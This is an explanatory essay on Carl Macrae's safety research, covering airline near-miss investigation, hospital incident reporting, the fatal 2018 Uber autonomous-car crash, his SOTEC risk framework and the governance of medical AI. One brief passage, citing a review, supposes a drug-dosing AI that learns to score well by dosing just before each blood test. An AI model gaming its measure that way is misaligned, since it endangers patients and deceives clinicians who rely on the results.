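# Carl Macrae on AI safety in healthcare and learning from autonomous-system failures

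## Macrae's career and his research on airline and hospital incidents

Carl Macrae is an applied psychologist who studies how organisations doing dangerous work learn from their failures. He began with airlines and hospitals and later turned to artificial intelligence (AI). His central claim is that AI failures are sociotechnical, meaning they come from the way people, organisations and technology interact as well as from software faults. He therefore wants independent bodies to investigate AI failures as they investigate air accidents, without assigning blame, to prevent future failures.

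Macrae took his first degree at Manchester and his doctorate at the University of East Anglia, where he studied airline safety investigators. He then moved into patient safety, working partly inside the English bodies responsible for it. TEQSA's conference biography, *Professor Carl Macrae*, lists posts including Special Advisor at the National Patient Safety Agency and Associate Director of Research and Evaluation at the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), a national investigator that his research had helped to bring about. In 2021 he also became national adviser on patient safety to the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and care in England (University of Nottingham, 2023).

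He is now Research Professor at THIS Institute, a Cambridge centre for research on healthcare improvement, where he leads work on AI. THIS Institute's *Professor Carl MacRae* also lists a part-time chair at Nottingham. Clark's undated notice of the appointment, *THIS Institute appoints Professor Carl Macrae to lead research on AI*, mentions an award Macrae won in 2024, so he moved in that year or later.

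### How airline investigators read a near miss

Macrae's book *Close Calls* (2014) opens with a Boeing 747 approaching Heathrow in fog on 21 November 1989. The aircraft had drifted so far off the runway's centre line that the crew came out of the cloud over the airport's perimeter fence. They put on full power, climbed away and cleared the Penta Hotel by about twelve feet. Safety specialists call this a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

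Airline pilots and engineers have to report any error or mishap that might affect safety. At a large airline they file tens of thousands of reports a year, many little more than a line long. One of Macrae's sample reports describes confusion over call signs because three flights with similar numbers leave the same station at about the same time. In another, a crew entered the wrong departure route into the flight computer and noticed only after take-off. Investigators have to decide which of these thousands of small events matter, and a wrong decision may go unnoticed until there is an accident.

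Macrae followed investigators over four years to learn how they decide. He watched them work for about 400 hours, discussed 464 incidents with them and held 39 interviews. The 26 investigators worked for five airlines and two state air safety agencies in Britain and Australia. But *Analyzing Near-Miss Events* (Macrae, 2007), a paper from the same research, shows that ten of them worked for one large airline, where he did all his observation, and that the three smaller airlines each supplied one investigator for a single interview. He built his account from field notes and transcripts, and took his emerging explanations back to the investigators for them to dispute. A study of this kind can describe expert judgement very closely, but it cannot show how many accidents that judgement prevents.

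Under standard guidance, managers assess risk by estimating how likely a bad outcome is and how severe it would be. The investigators found this of little use because they believed that almost any small failure could contribute to a crash if it coincided with certain others. One of them pointed to the Paris Concorde crash of July 2000, which began when the aircraft ran over a strip of metal on the runway. The investigator said that every factor in that accident occurs somewhere every day. If the office ranked reports by the worst conceivable outcome, every report would count as a catastrophe. So the investigators asked what had stopped the event from becoming a disaster, and what safeguards would have remained if that had failed too.

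Macrae found that investigators looked for defences that an incident had left unused. This is more demanding than resilience in the usual sense, which is the capacity of people and organisations to notice disruptions, adapt to them and recover before harm results. For example, if a crew flying towards high ground pulled up in response to the automatic ground-proximity alarm, the investigators considered this about as bad as an incident gets. Even though the plane landed safely, no other defence would have remained if the alarm had failed. A cockpit collision warning worried them less if the pilots were expecting it and the air traffic controller had also spotted the conflict.

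They also saw a defence as more than a piece of equipment. A ground-proximity alarm, for example, only gives a warning. Whether it protects anyone depends on how the crew respond, which in turn depends on their training, the written procedures and someone checking that the procedures work. Macrae later made much the same argument about AI.

Each report contained so little that investigators had to draw on what they already knew to spot a possible problem. Over two months, investigators in one office noticed reports of cargo that had come loose in the hold, about three in the first month and seven in the second, and traced them all to the same terminal. In another case, an aircraft used nearly the whole length of a wet runway to land. The report seemed dull until an investigator remembered that another airline's aircraft had run off the end of a waterlogged runway, and began to question how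 crews were handling their approaches. Sometimes a detail looked wrong, as when a crew abandoned a take-off because of an engine warning and the airline's engineering control centre cleared them to leave once they had run the engine twice. An investigator thought that this type of warning called for more checks, and the engine specialists agreed.

The fourth kind of clue was novelty. Pilots of one aircraft type were known to hit the switch for full power by mistake while landing, because the manufacturer had put it where its other aircraft have a different switch. The investigators considered this a familiar problem and not in itself unsafe, until one crew made the mistake, were slow to realise it and flew the resulting climb badly. The investigators often had only two or three events to go on, far too few for statistics. They talked openly about signs they had missed.

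Safety offices have no executive power, so an investigator who decides that something is wrong cannot order anyone to fix it. Instead, investigators ask an engineer to check a part, a manager to debrief a crew or a specialist to review a procedure. Some of these enquiries grow into investigations that last months and involve contractors and manufacturers, and a large airline may have several hundred open at once. The office also sends regular briefings to senior managers and newsletters to staff, and prepares papers for the board, which makes it awkward for a department to ignore a problem attributed to it.

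Investigators apply this pressure selectively. At one airport, ground staff kept guiding aircraft too close to a building, and an engine hit a concrete pillar. The investigators first left the matter to the local managers, who seemed to have a plan, but stepped in when the problem continued. In another case, a pilot's seat slid forward during a landing, which could have thrown the pilot onto the controls. The investigators did not step in, because the engineers had replaced the worn rails and the manufacturer was already looking into it.

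People outside aviation pay attention to these routines because of the industry's safety record. John Downer, who reviewed the book for the LSE Review of Books, calculated that the accident rate of 1929 would mean more than 7,000 fatal airline crashes a year at today's volume of traffic. But better aircraft and tighter regulation also contributed to the decline, and an ethnography can't measure how much of it was due to investigators. Macrae wrote that his concepts captured the ideals of the work, that he was not claiming anyone lived up to those ideals, and that whether the concepts would apply in other fields was an empirical question.

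### What hospitals copied and what they left out

Healthcare had been borrowing from aviation for years, but Macrae (2015) argued in *The problem with incident reporting*, printed in *BMJ Quality & Safety* in 2016, that it had borrowed the wrong part. In the early patient-safety movement's favourite image, the "orange wire", a mechanic finds a defective orange wire in one aircraft, and the whole industry soon checks that wire in every aircraft of the type. Reformers hoped that incident reporting, in which staff report safety events and near misses, would do the same for hospitals.

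Hospitals acquired online forms, databases and schemes for sorting reports into categories, but not investigators. In aviation, reporting systems grew out of decades of routine investigation of serious accidents, so people knew what to do with a report when it came in. Healthcare had no such history. Macrae wrote that healthcare had reproduced the filing cabinets that British Airways owned in 1989. A Department of Health report of 2000 had described these as 47 four-drawer cabinets of old investigations, most of them of only historic interest.

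The National Health Service (NHS) asked staff to report any unintended or unexpected event that led or could have led to harm. Falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in its national system, but an investigator learns little from one more ordinary fall. In the article, Macrae proposes counting common falls by other means and keeping incident reporting for serious, unusual or surprising events. He also proposes specific criteria that direct attention to known dangers, such as missing equipment or understaffing, with a general category for everything else.

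He would also ask for less detail on the form and put the effort into the investigation. If a nurse gives a patient someone else's medicine, that fact is enough to start an inquiry, and other details recorded at that stage may well be wrong.

Many hospital systems send incident reports to the reporter's own manager, who may keep bad news from reaching senior staff or use it to discipline people. Neither is compatible with a just culture, in which people can report errors and concerns without being unfairly blamed or punished. Airlines typically send reports to an independent safety team that answers to the board. Macrae recommends the same for hospitals, with a national investigator for the most serious cases. He also wants staff to help investigate what they report, whereas many now get little or no response. He thinks managers should answer for the improvements they make after an incident,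 because holding them accountable for the number of incidents gives them a reason to manipulate it.

The diagnosis is persuasive, but the article is an essay with no new data, and its central comparison is lopsided. Macrae's table compares the principles of other industries with the common practices of healthcare, and almost any field will look poor when its practices are judged against another field's principles. His airline fieldwork shows that some safety offices work roughly as he describes, but not that hospitals would become safer by copying them. Hospitals differ from airlines in ways that could matter; for example, many of their patients are already very ill.

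A research group replied to Macrae in the same journal with *Opportunities for incident reporting*. The group had analysed more than 50,000 free-text reports from general practice and other primary care. It agreed that simply collecting more reports was not desirable, but argued that people could learn from the reports with the right methods, and saw a case for seeking them from particular disciplines. Macrae had accepted that analysing databases has some use, so the disagreement is mostly about how to use limited time.

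### Why report counts do not measure safety

His objection to using reports as a measure of safety is harder to dispute, because it is arithmetic. The number of reports equals the number of events multiplied by the share that staff report, so a hospital that knows only the number of reports cannot work out either of the others. Report counts can therefore badly mislead. For example, if hospitals A and B each had 1,000 safety events in a year, but staff reported 10% of them at A and 30% at B, B would have three times as many reports for the same number of events.

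| Invented case | Events | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Hospital B | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| Hospital B a year later, if care improves | 600 | 30% | 180 |
| Hospital B a year later, if staff lose trust | 1,000 | 15% | 150 |

The two hospitals are equally dangerous, yet B, the more open one, looks three times worse. The last two rows are more troubling. If B prevents 400 events, its reports fall to 180, still well above A's figure. If it prevents none but frightens staff into reporting less, they fall to 150, which looks like a greater improvement. Treating a high count as good news, as many health systems do, doesn't solve the problem either. Macrae points out that repeated reports of the same kind of event suggest that the hospital is learning little from what its staff diligently report.

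Finding the share of events that hospitals report requires a separate count of the events. In *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025), the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) took harm that its own reviewers had already identified and asked whether the hospitals had recorded it. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) gives the numbers. The reviewers had found 299 harm events among 770 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2018. In 2023, 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 of those events. They had failed to capture 49% of them, and it was unclear from their answers whether they had captured another 16%.

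An earlier HHS OIG report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, put the share captured at 14%. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the earlier figure covered incident reporting alone and the later one included other surveillance systems.

The American findings support Macrae on what happened after hospitals captured an event. Hospitals investigated few of the events they captured and made improvements after even fewer. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* counted 94 captured events. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these to outside authorities, and hospitals reported five of the 15.

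The reasons hospitals missed half of the harm events fit Macrae's argument less well. Staff often did not regard the events as harm, frequently because their hospital defined harm narrowly. HHS OIG wants federal agencies to agree on common definitions and a taxonomy so that hospitals capture more events, whereas Macrae had listed faith in taxonomies and the urge to report everything among healthcare's mistakes. The two positions are compatible if a hospital measures harm by checking a sample of patients, as HHS OIG did, and uses staff reports to decide what to investigate. But a hospital that adopted Macrae's narrower criteria without also hiring investigators would probably know less about harm to its patients.

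## What the fatal Uber crash showed about failures of autonomous systems

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators, the company and the press published a great deal about how it happened. Macrae (2022) used this material in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* to work out where the risks come from in autonomous and intelligent systems (AIS), his term for technologies that reason and act to some degree without real-time human input. He had much more to work from than the airline investigators he had studied earlier, who often had only a line or two.

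### The last six seconds

Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue at 9:58 p.m., away from any crossing. A Volvo running Uber's driving software was approaching at about 44 miles per hour. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The timings below come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame.

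| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Treated her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | The same |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
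| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The software never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. To predict where an object would go, it combined the usual behaviour of that kind of object with the positions it had already tracked. But whenever it reclassified an object, it stopped using the earlier positions. It therefore treated her as a series of new objects with no history, even though she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had also not designed the software to expect that pedestrians might cross away from a crossing.

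Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when it began. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if that would avoid the collision. If hard braking could only make the impact less severe, the car instead sounded an alarm and slowed gradually.

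Even without the one-second delay, the car would probably still have hit Herzberg, though more slowly, because Uber had also limited how sharply it could brake. The software could slow the car by at most 7 metres per second squared, and could build up to that by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Reaching full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds, and the car had 1.2 seconds left when the delay began. The 4.4 seconds before the delay mattered more, because the software had detected Herzberg but failed to predict where she was going. When Uber later simulated the crash with revised software that kept an object's history and allowed for people crossing anywhere, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

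### The safeguards Uber had removed

The Volvo came with an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. In 17 of them, its system slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, restaged the crash with a dummy, the car also either missed the dummy or slowed significantly. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had resolved the technical conflict by changing its radar frequency, and it left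 Volvo's system on.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person. Uber told investigators that this let it run more test cars and that a new tablet had made recording simpler. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two safety drivers, according to Fortune (2019).

The operator, Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone on the night of the crash. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Vasquez disputes part of this account. According to *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), she claims that Uber told her to monitor the messaging service Slack continuously, while Uber says she was supposed to do so only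 when she wasn't driving. She also believed that an automatic braking system was on. Prosecutors indicted only Vasquez.

The NTSB named the vehicle operator's distraction as the probable cause. It added that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and done too little about automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. It attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement.

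Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. It therefore lacked a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks across the organisation. Yet it had reason to know that operators were using their phones, because it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone rule in the year before the crash, even though supervisors seldom checked the in-car videos. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's videos.

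*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper comparing AI with earlier disasters, lists the crash alongside Chernobyl and Air France 447 as a case of organisations shifting responsibility onto operators and users. Without denying that the operator failed, Macrae asks why so much depended on her and why nobody noticed that the arrangement was unsafe. His account of the crash matches the NTSB's on the main facts but simplifies Uber's braking rule. He writes that the software could not brake hard once a collision was imminent, but that restriction applied only if the permitted braking could not prevent the collision.

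### Five sources of risk

Macrae collected 48 public documents: 18 from the federal investigation, seven from Uber and 23 from the press. He analysed them by constant comparison, which means labelling every relevant passage, comparing the labels and merging them into broader concepts until these account for all the material. He then checked the concepts against existing theories of accidents. From this he developed the SOTEC framework, which sorts the sources of risk in AIS into five domains: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. He named 24 patterns of risk, or recurring ways of failing, within these domains.

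Structural risks come from how a system's parts depend on one another. This domain is based on Charles Perrow's theory that catastrophic accidents may be inevitable in systems whose parts interact unpredictably and are so tightly linked that failures spread before anyone can stop them. Macrae calls one such pattern a "failure cascade". In Tempe, the wrong classifications prevented a correct prediction, which delayed any reaction until hard braking was no longer allowed. He calls another pattern a "vigilance dependency", because the safety of the whole system relied on one person never looking away.

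Organisational risks come from how people manage, staff and support the work. James Reason, whose ideas Macrae uses here, assumed that people will always make errors and asked whether several layers of defence would catch them. Macrae classes the cut from two operators to one as "supervisory degradation". It removed a second observer whose presence might have discouraged the remaining operator from watching television. "Invisible automation" describes the operator's position during the one-second delay, when the software had recognised an emergency but she had no way of knowing.

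Technological risks come from what a machine can and cannot do. Macrae analyses them using Nancy Leveson's work on how designers and operators lose control of a technology. The software's loss of Herzberg's earlier positions is "hazard masking", because a design feature hid the danger. The one-second delay is "sensitivity smoothing", in which designers make a machine run more smoothly by weakening its response to warnings.

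Epistemic risks come from gaps and errors in what people know about a system. The sociologist John Downer has argued that some accidents happen because the scientific theories or models behind a technology are wrong. Uber's ignorance was more ordinary, because its own staff had the information. Operators regularly met people crossing the road where there was no crosswalk, and Uber trained them to watch for this but did not prepare the software for it. Macrae calls this "insensitivity to experience". He uses "learning lag" for cases where operations produce surprises faster than an organisation can study them.

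The cultural domain covers shared values, beliefs and habits. Barry Turner had described how disasters develop over long periods while people misread the warnings, and Diane Vaughan had described how groups gradually come to accept departures from their own standards. At Uber, Macrae found "performative production", the pursuit of a public metric that is a poor measure of safety, which here was the number of miles driven autonomously. He also found "existential pressure", in which fear for the organisation's survival leads to overambitious targets.

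The other 14 patterns are below, with the kind of evidence Macrae cites for each.

| Domain | Pattern | Example at Uber | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Disruption amplifiers | The delay let an ordinary road crossing become an emergency | Federal |
| Structural | Test permeabilities | New software could reach public roads without passing set track tests | Federal, Uber, press |
| Organisational | Governance gaps | There was no safety management system | Federal |
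| Organisational | Regulatory voids | Arizona did not monitor the safety of the tests | Federal, press |
| Organisational | Competency limits | Nobody had operational safety as a dedicated job | Federal, Uber |
| Technological | Automation immaturity | Operators reportedly had to intervene every one to three miles | Press |
| Technological | Capability constraints | The software would not brake hard just to soften a crash | Federal, press |
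| Technological | Autonomy reliance | Volvo's emergency braking was off | Federal |
| Epistemic | Operational disengagement | Uber reportedly disbanded a team that tested cars in difficult situations | Federal, Uber, press |
| Epistemic | Simulatory inattention | Uber reportedly paid simulation engineers less than their colleagues | Federal, press |
| Epistemic | Competitive secrecy | Staff reportedly met discouragement when they sought data on safety weaknesses | Press |
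| Cultural | Concern quashing | Staff could not ground the fleet over a safety concern | Uber, press |
| Cultural | Developmental disintegration | Teams reportedly tested cars with little coordination | Federal, Uber, press |
| Cultural | Presumptive reliability | Uber assumed that lone operators would stay alert for hours | Federal |

### From commercial pressure to delayed braking

Macrae argues that patterns in different domains reinforce one another. In his main example, Uber's fear for its survival combined with a fixation on mileage. In 2016, its then chief executive said the company had to be among the first to market with self-driving cars or it would be finished. By 2018, its self-driving unit was reportedly aiming to launch a driverless taxi service within the year, while a new chief executive considered closing the unit. According to press reports, the push for miles contributed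 to the decision to use one operator per car.

The wish to give passengers a comfortable ride reportedly affected how the car braked. In November 2017 managers reportedly issued "rider-experience metrics" that allowed no more than one bad experience per ride. A few days later, according to the same reporting, engineers removed the car's ability to brake hard in an emergency. Macrae links the one-second delay to the same wish for comfort. On the night of the crash, a lone operator was supervising software that delayed braking, and she was expected to step in.

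The end of this chain is much better supported than the beginning. The NTSB documented the single operator and the delay, and explained how each made testing more dangerous. But Uber said the delay was meant to prevent false alarms, and the NTSB also recorded that Uber stopped carrying passengers in November 2017 to concentrate on development. Comfort may still have mattered, since Uber was preparing a service for paying customers and fewer false alarms also make the ride smoother. The mileage explanation fits better with what Uber told investigators, because running more test cars is one way to drive more miles. Macrae is careful about motives and mostly writes that one thing was "reportedly associated" with another.

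### Growing no faster than the capacity to learn

Macrae's main lesson is that "operational activity should be scaled to epistemic capacity", meaning that a company should not run more cars than it can learn from. One Uber test car had reportedly driven on the pavement and another had nearly caused a collision in the next lane, yet nobody reviewed these near misses for several days. An experienced manager eventually followed them up and warned that the fleet had grown too large for the staff who analysed its incidents. A few days before Herzberg died, he recommended that Uber "not drive the cars more than is necessary".

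A test fleet can produce surprising events faster than staff can review them. Uber kept 40 test cars in Tempe. Suppose each had produced two such events a day and staff could review 60 of the resulting 80. After two weeks, 280 events would be waiting, and a new one would wait nearly five days for review. With 30 cars, or enough reviewers for 40, the backlog would not grow. The move to single operators made the problem worse because it put more cars on the road and left fewer people in each to notice what the car did.

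This rule is sensible and follows from Macrae's airline research, where the value of a report depended on someone having time to investigate it. But he doesn't say how to measure an organisation's capacity to learn, so a company can't use the rule to work out how many cars are too many. It is also unclear whether faster reviews would have saved Herzberg, because the near misses he describes did not involve pedestrians crossing the road, and Uber already knew that people did so. In the same paper, Macrae proposes seven components of a wider system for learning from failures, including independent investigation.

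### How far one crash can support the framework

One crash cannot show that the framework's 24 patterns recur. Macrae did not compare Uber with developers that avoided a fatal crash, some of which may have had the same ambitious targets and anxious managers, so the framework can't be used to determine which patterns make an accident more likely, or by how much. He called it provisional and suggested that it might also explain other failures, such as the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms briefly sent American share prices plunging. He chose these examples as illustrations because they seemed to fit.

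Macrae is also the paper's only author and describes no check by a second coder, so another researcher might have drawn the categories differently. Many of them overlap. For example, the one-second delay is used as evidence for disruption amplifiers, failure cascades, invisible automation and sensitivity smoothing. The number of categories found in an accident would therefore be a poor guide to how many separate things went wrong. All 24 categories describe the system and its makers, so none covers Herzberg's impairment, which the NTSB considered a possible factor.

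Macrae's evidence is weakest on knowledge and culture. For four patterns (automation immaturity, learning lag, competitive secrecy and existential pressure), he relies only on press reports about Uber. Two reporters, at Insider and The Information, wrote 11 of the 23 press articles, and the evidence for learning lag comes from a single article about a whistleblower. The reporters had several sources inside the company, and some published internal emails. But people who speak to the press after a death may have grievances, and hindsight makes old warnings look clearer. Some of the cultural findings have stronger support. Uber acknowledged that counting miles could create "perverse incentives", and the federal investigation supports Macrae's finding about the company's faith in human vigilance.

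### What happened when others used it

In *The AI Two-Step*, Chris Ansell praises Macrae for asking how a technology interacts with the organisation around it as well as how it fails on its own. In *Applying the “SOTEC” framework of sociotechnical risk analysis*, Winter, Downer and colleagues (2024) tried out the framework on a swarm of 20 small robots. Engineers at the University of Bristol were developing the robots to store and fetch people's belongings in a public cloakroom. The robots had not left the laboratory, so the researchers imagined an events company using them for up to 1,000 guests.

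Macrae had not explained how to apply SOTEC, so the team devised its own procedure. Winter worked with a computer scientist and two swarm engineers, and explained the five domains using the Uber crash. He then wrote a scenario for each pattern, asked the engineers whether it was plausible, revised it and turned it into a proposed regulatory requirement. In one scenario, a robot with a broken camera behaves as if it is carrying a box, and the other robots give way to it, which clogs the whole cloakroom. The matching requirement is that the swarm must detect and contain such faults.

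The engineers recognised 22 of the 24 patterns. The researchers renamed the other two, which were both epistemic. They changed "simulatory inattention" to "insufficient testing", and the meaning changed too. Macrae had criticised Uber for using simulation too little, whereas the swarm engineers risked trusting it too much. In the researchers' example, a robot that moves 30 centimetres to avoid an obstacle in simulation might move only 10 in reality. The researchers also changed "competitive secrecy" to "technical novelty" but kept Macrae's definition, which is about withholding safety data.

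The engineers recognised 22 patterns, which is encouraging but weak evidence. They were judging scenarios that Winter had written for them from Macrae's list, and almost any organisation can imagine poor supervision or commercial pressure. An earlier safety analysis had already prompted them to consider many of the swarm's risks, and there was no comparison group working without SOTEC, so the study can't show how many risks the framework added. Winter and colleagues acknowledge that the results depended on the engineers' assumptions and describe the work as illustrative. The trial was also not fully independent, because Downer had commented on drafts of Macrae's paper and Downer's theories underlie its epistemic domain.

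In *Preparing for Public Safety Assurance in the Energy Transition* (2025), a Future Fuels CRC guide for the Australian gas industry, Jan Hayes and Sarah Maslen of RMIT University keep Macrae's five domains but replace his 24 patterns with risks of their own, such as "confident ignorance" and "lying at work". The domains may therefore be broad enough to use in other fields, while the patterns need rewriting for each one. Macrae himself revised the patterns for healthcare in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (2024).

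A harder test would be to apply the original list to another real accident, such as the later crash in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) identifies technical weaknesses that fit SOTEC easily, including the car's poor understanding of its surroundings after the collision. But much of the damage to Cruise came from its reluctance to admit what had happened and its mishandling of regulators. Competitive secrecy covers part of this, but most of Macrae's patterns concern how an accident happens rather than how a company behaves afterwards.

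## Governing the safety of AI in healthcare

Macrae made a similar argument about medicine three years before his paper on the Uber crash. *Governing the safety of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2019), a four-page essay in *BMJ Quality & Safety*, was his reply to a review of the risks of machine learning, in which software learns to make predictions from large numbers of examples. He accepted the reviewers' list of technical risks but thought that anyone governing medical AI would also have to examine how people build the software and what happens in the hospitals that use it.

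Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, sorted the risks by how soon hospitals were likely to face them. In the short term, software may be used with patients or equipment unlike those in its training data, treat a missed cancer as no worse than a false alarm, give no reasons for its predictions, or make them with too little information. Later, busy clinicians may stop checking a system that is usually right. A system may also make its own predictions come true. For example, if it gives some cancer patients a poor prognosis, doctors may offer them palliative care instead of treatment that could have cured them.

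The longest-term risks came from machines that act alone and keep learning. A machine that controls a blood-thinning drug might learn to score well by giving a pulse of the drug just before each blood test, while the patient's clotting is poorly controlled the rest of the time.

### Who decides how many cancers to miss

Challen and colleagues noted that dermatologists over-diagnose skin cancer because missing one is so serious, and wanted developers to train software with the consequences of both kinds of error in mind. Macrae asked who decides how to weigh those consequences, on what evidence, and whether the balance suits the clinic that will use the software.

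Suppose 100 of the 10,000 people in a screening programme have cancer. Software gives every scan a score, and someone must choose the score above which the clinic calls a patient back.

| Invented threshold | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call nobody back | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| High | 80 | 20 | 198 | 218 |
| Low | 95 | 5 | 990 | 995 |

A developer who wanted only to minimise errors would call nobody back and miss every cancer. Moving from the high threshold to the low one finds 15 more cancers and causes 792 more false alarms, or about 53 for each extra cancer. The low threshold is better only if missing a cancer is more than about 53 times as bad as a false alarm. A programmer may end up making this judgement about patients' lives without anyone noticing.

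The right threshold also depends on how many people the clinic can test. The low threshold sends 1,085 people for further tests and the high one sends 278. If the clinic can test only 500 promptly, the low threshold creates a long queue, and some of those waiting have cancer. Macrae pointed out that if the software later contributed to harm, investigators would need to know how the developers had chosen the balance.

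### Investigating a model that nobody can read

Macrae argued that investigators can examine a deep neural network's mistakes even though its predictions come from a huge set of numerical weights, which don't add up to reasoning that a person can follow. They investigate a doctor's mistake without examining the doctor's neurons, by asking what information the doctor had, whether anything constrained the decision, whether there were gaps in training and who was checking the work. If the developers kept records, investigators can ask similar questions about software, such as what its designers wanted it to do and what data they trained it on.

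Challen and colleagues give the example of a system for reading eye scans. Its developers found that it worked on images from one machine but not from another, so they had to standardise the images first. An investigator could discover a problem like that without deciphering the network.

The analogy works less well for an isolated error. An investigator can ask a doctor what she was thinking and has a fair idea of the mistakes that tired doctors make, but neural networks make stranger mistakes. A developer whom Macrae later interviewed said that a network might go wrong because a single pixel was out of place, and design records are unlikely to explain such an error.

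Macrae conceded that some methods may be unsuitable for safety-critical work because nobody can fully explain them and because they need large amounts of old data, which suit conditions that change little. He didn't say which methods these were or how a regulator should identify them. So in his view, failures should still be investigated when the software is opaque, but its opacity may be a good reason not to use it at all.

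### When the software hands the case back

Challen and colleagues recommended that software "fail safe" by giving no prediction when its confidence is low, leaving the decision to the clinician. Macrae objected that this is safe only if the clinician can still do the job. Clinicians who have relied on AI for years may have lost the skill (known as deskilling), and the cases left to them will often be the hard ones.

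He compared this to Air France 447, the airliner lost over the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected in level flight because its data had become unreliable. On its own, this was what a fail-safe device should do, but the crew had little experience of recovering an aircraft by hand at high altitude. Macrae linked their inexperience to a loss of flying skills across the industry, and concluded that hospitals would need deliberate ways of keeping clinicians in practice.

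The same developer raised another difficulty in the later interviews. Neural networks can be highly confident and wrong, in which case the software never hands the case back.

### Safety cases before clinical use

Macrae wanted developers to publish a detailed safety case before anyone used an AI system in patient care. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, define a safety case as a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate as intended in a defined environment. Macrae's version would cover the hospital's arrangements as well as the software. In the screening example, it would have to state and justify the threshold and show that the clinic could cope with the number of people called back. He also wanted AI systems to carry event recorders, because even well-tested technologies fail.

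Habli and colleagues doubt that a fixed document can do this job. They consider AI Clinician, an experimental system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For each four-hour period, it uses 48 items from the patient's record to recommend doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. But the record does not include all the fluid that a patient loses or retains, so the system might recommend more fluid for someone who visibly has too much already.

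A clinician at the bedside could overrule the software. However, the software adds little if clinicians work out their own answer every time, and nobody is checking its advice if they simply accept it. Habli and colleagues therefore argue that a safety case has to include the clinician. It also has to change after the system goes into use, because staff adapt to the software and the original assumptions stop being true.

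Macrae had said much the same about governance in general, which he thought must adapt quickly in response to experience. But he did not explain how often developers should revise a safety case or who could reject a bad one. The essay has no data of its own and is best read as a list of questions that a purely technical review would miss.

### What people working with medical AI feared

The first research Macrae called for was a map of the sociotechnical risks of AI in healthcare. To make one, he interviewed 35 people between August 2019 and August 2021, speaking to five of them twice. All worked in or with the English healthcare system. Seventeen were regulators or worked for national standard-setting and policy bodies. The others were seven people from technology companies, six clinicians, three managers, a human factors specialist and a patient representative.

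The study went online in January 2024 and later appeared in a *Risk Analysis* special issue on AI. Bier, Borgonovo and colleagues list that issue under 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence for Risk Analysis and the Risks of AI*, so a 2025 citation refers to the same interview study.

Macrae started with the SOTEC patterns from the Uber crash, sorted transcript passages under them and changed the patterns where they didn't fit. He added "embedded biases" because participants were very worried about unfairness to particular groups and the Uber analysis had no pattern for it. He also added "functionality hype", for exaggerated claims about what a product can do, and dropped "existential pressure", which had described Uber's fear for its survival. This left 25 patterns.

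Macrae dropped existential pressure because nothing in the interviews suggested that it was a prominent issue. This is weak evidence that medical AI companies don't face such pressure, because only seven participants worked for them and his list of interview topics did not include the companies' finances.

Macrae's larger change was to match every risk with a source of resilience. Several of these pairs concern software that sorts X-rays. Some systems could remove a patient from the radiologist's list if they found nothing abnormal, so no clinician would ever look at the image. Macrae calls this risk "autonomy reliance" and pairs it with "autonomous redundancy", which means keeping other safeguards in place. One manager was much less worried where a human eventually reported on every image. Otherwise, the manager said, a patient cleared by the software could return six months later with something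 that had been obvious on the first image.

The word "normal" is misleading here. A regulator explained that a system might recognise 100 abnormalities and still not recognise a normal image, because the patient could have a condition the system was not designed to find. This is "hazard masking". Its counterpart, "hazard highlighting", would require the result to show which problems the software can detect.

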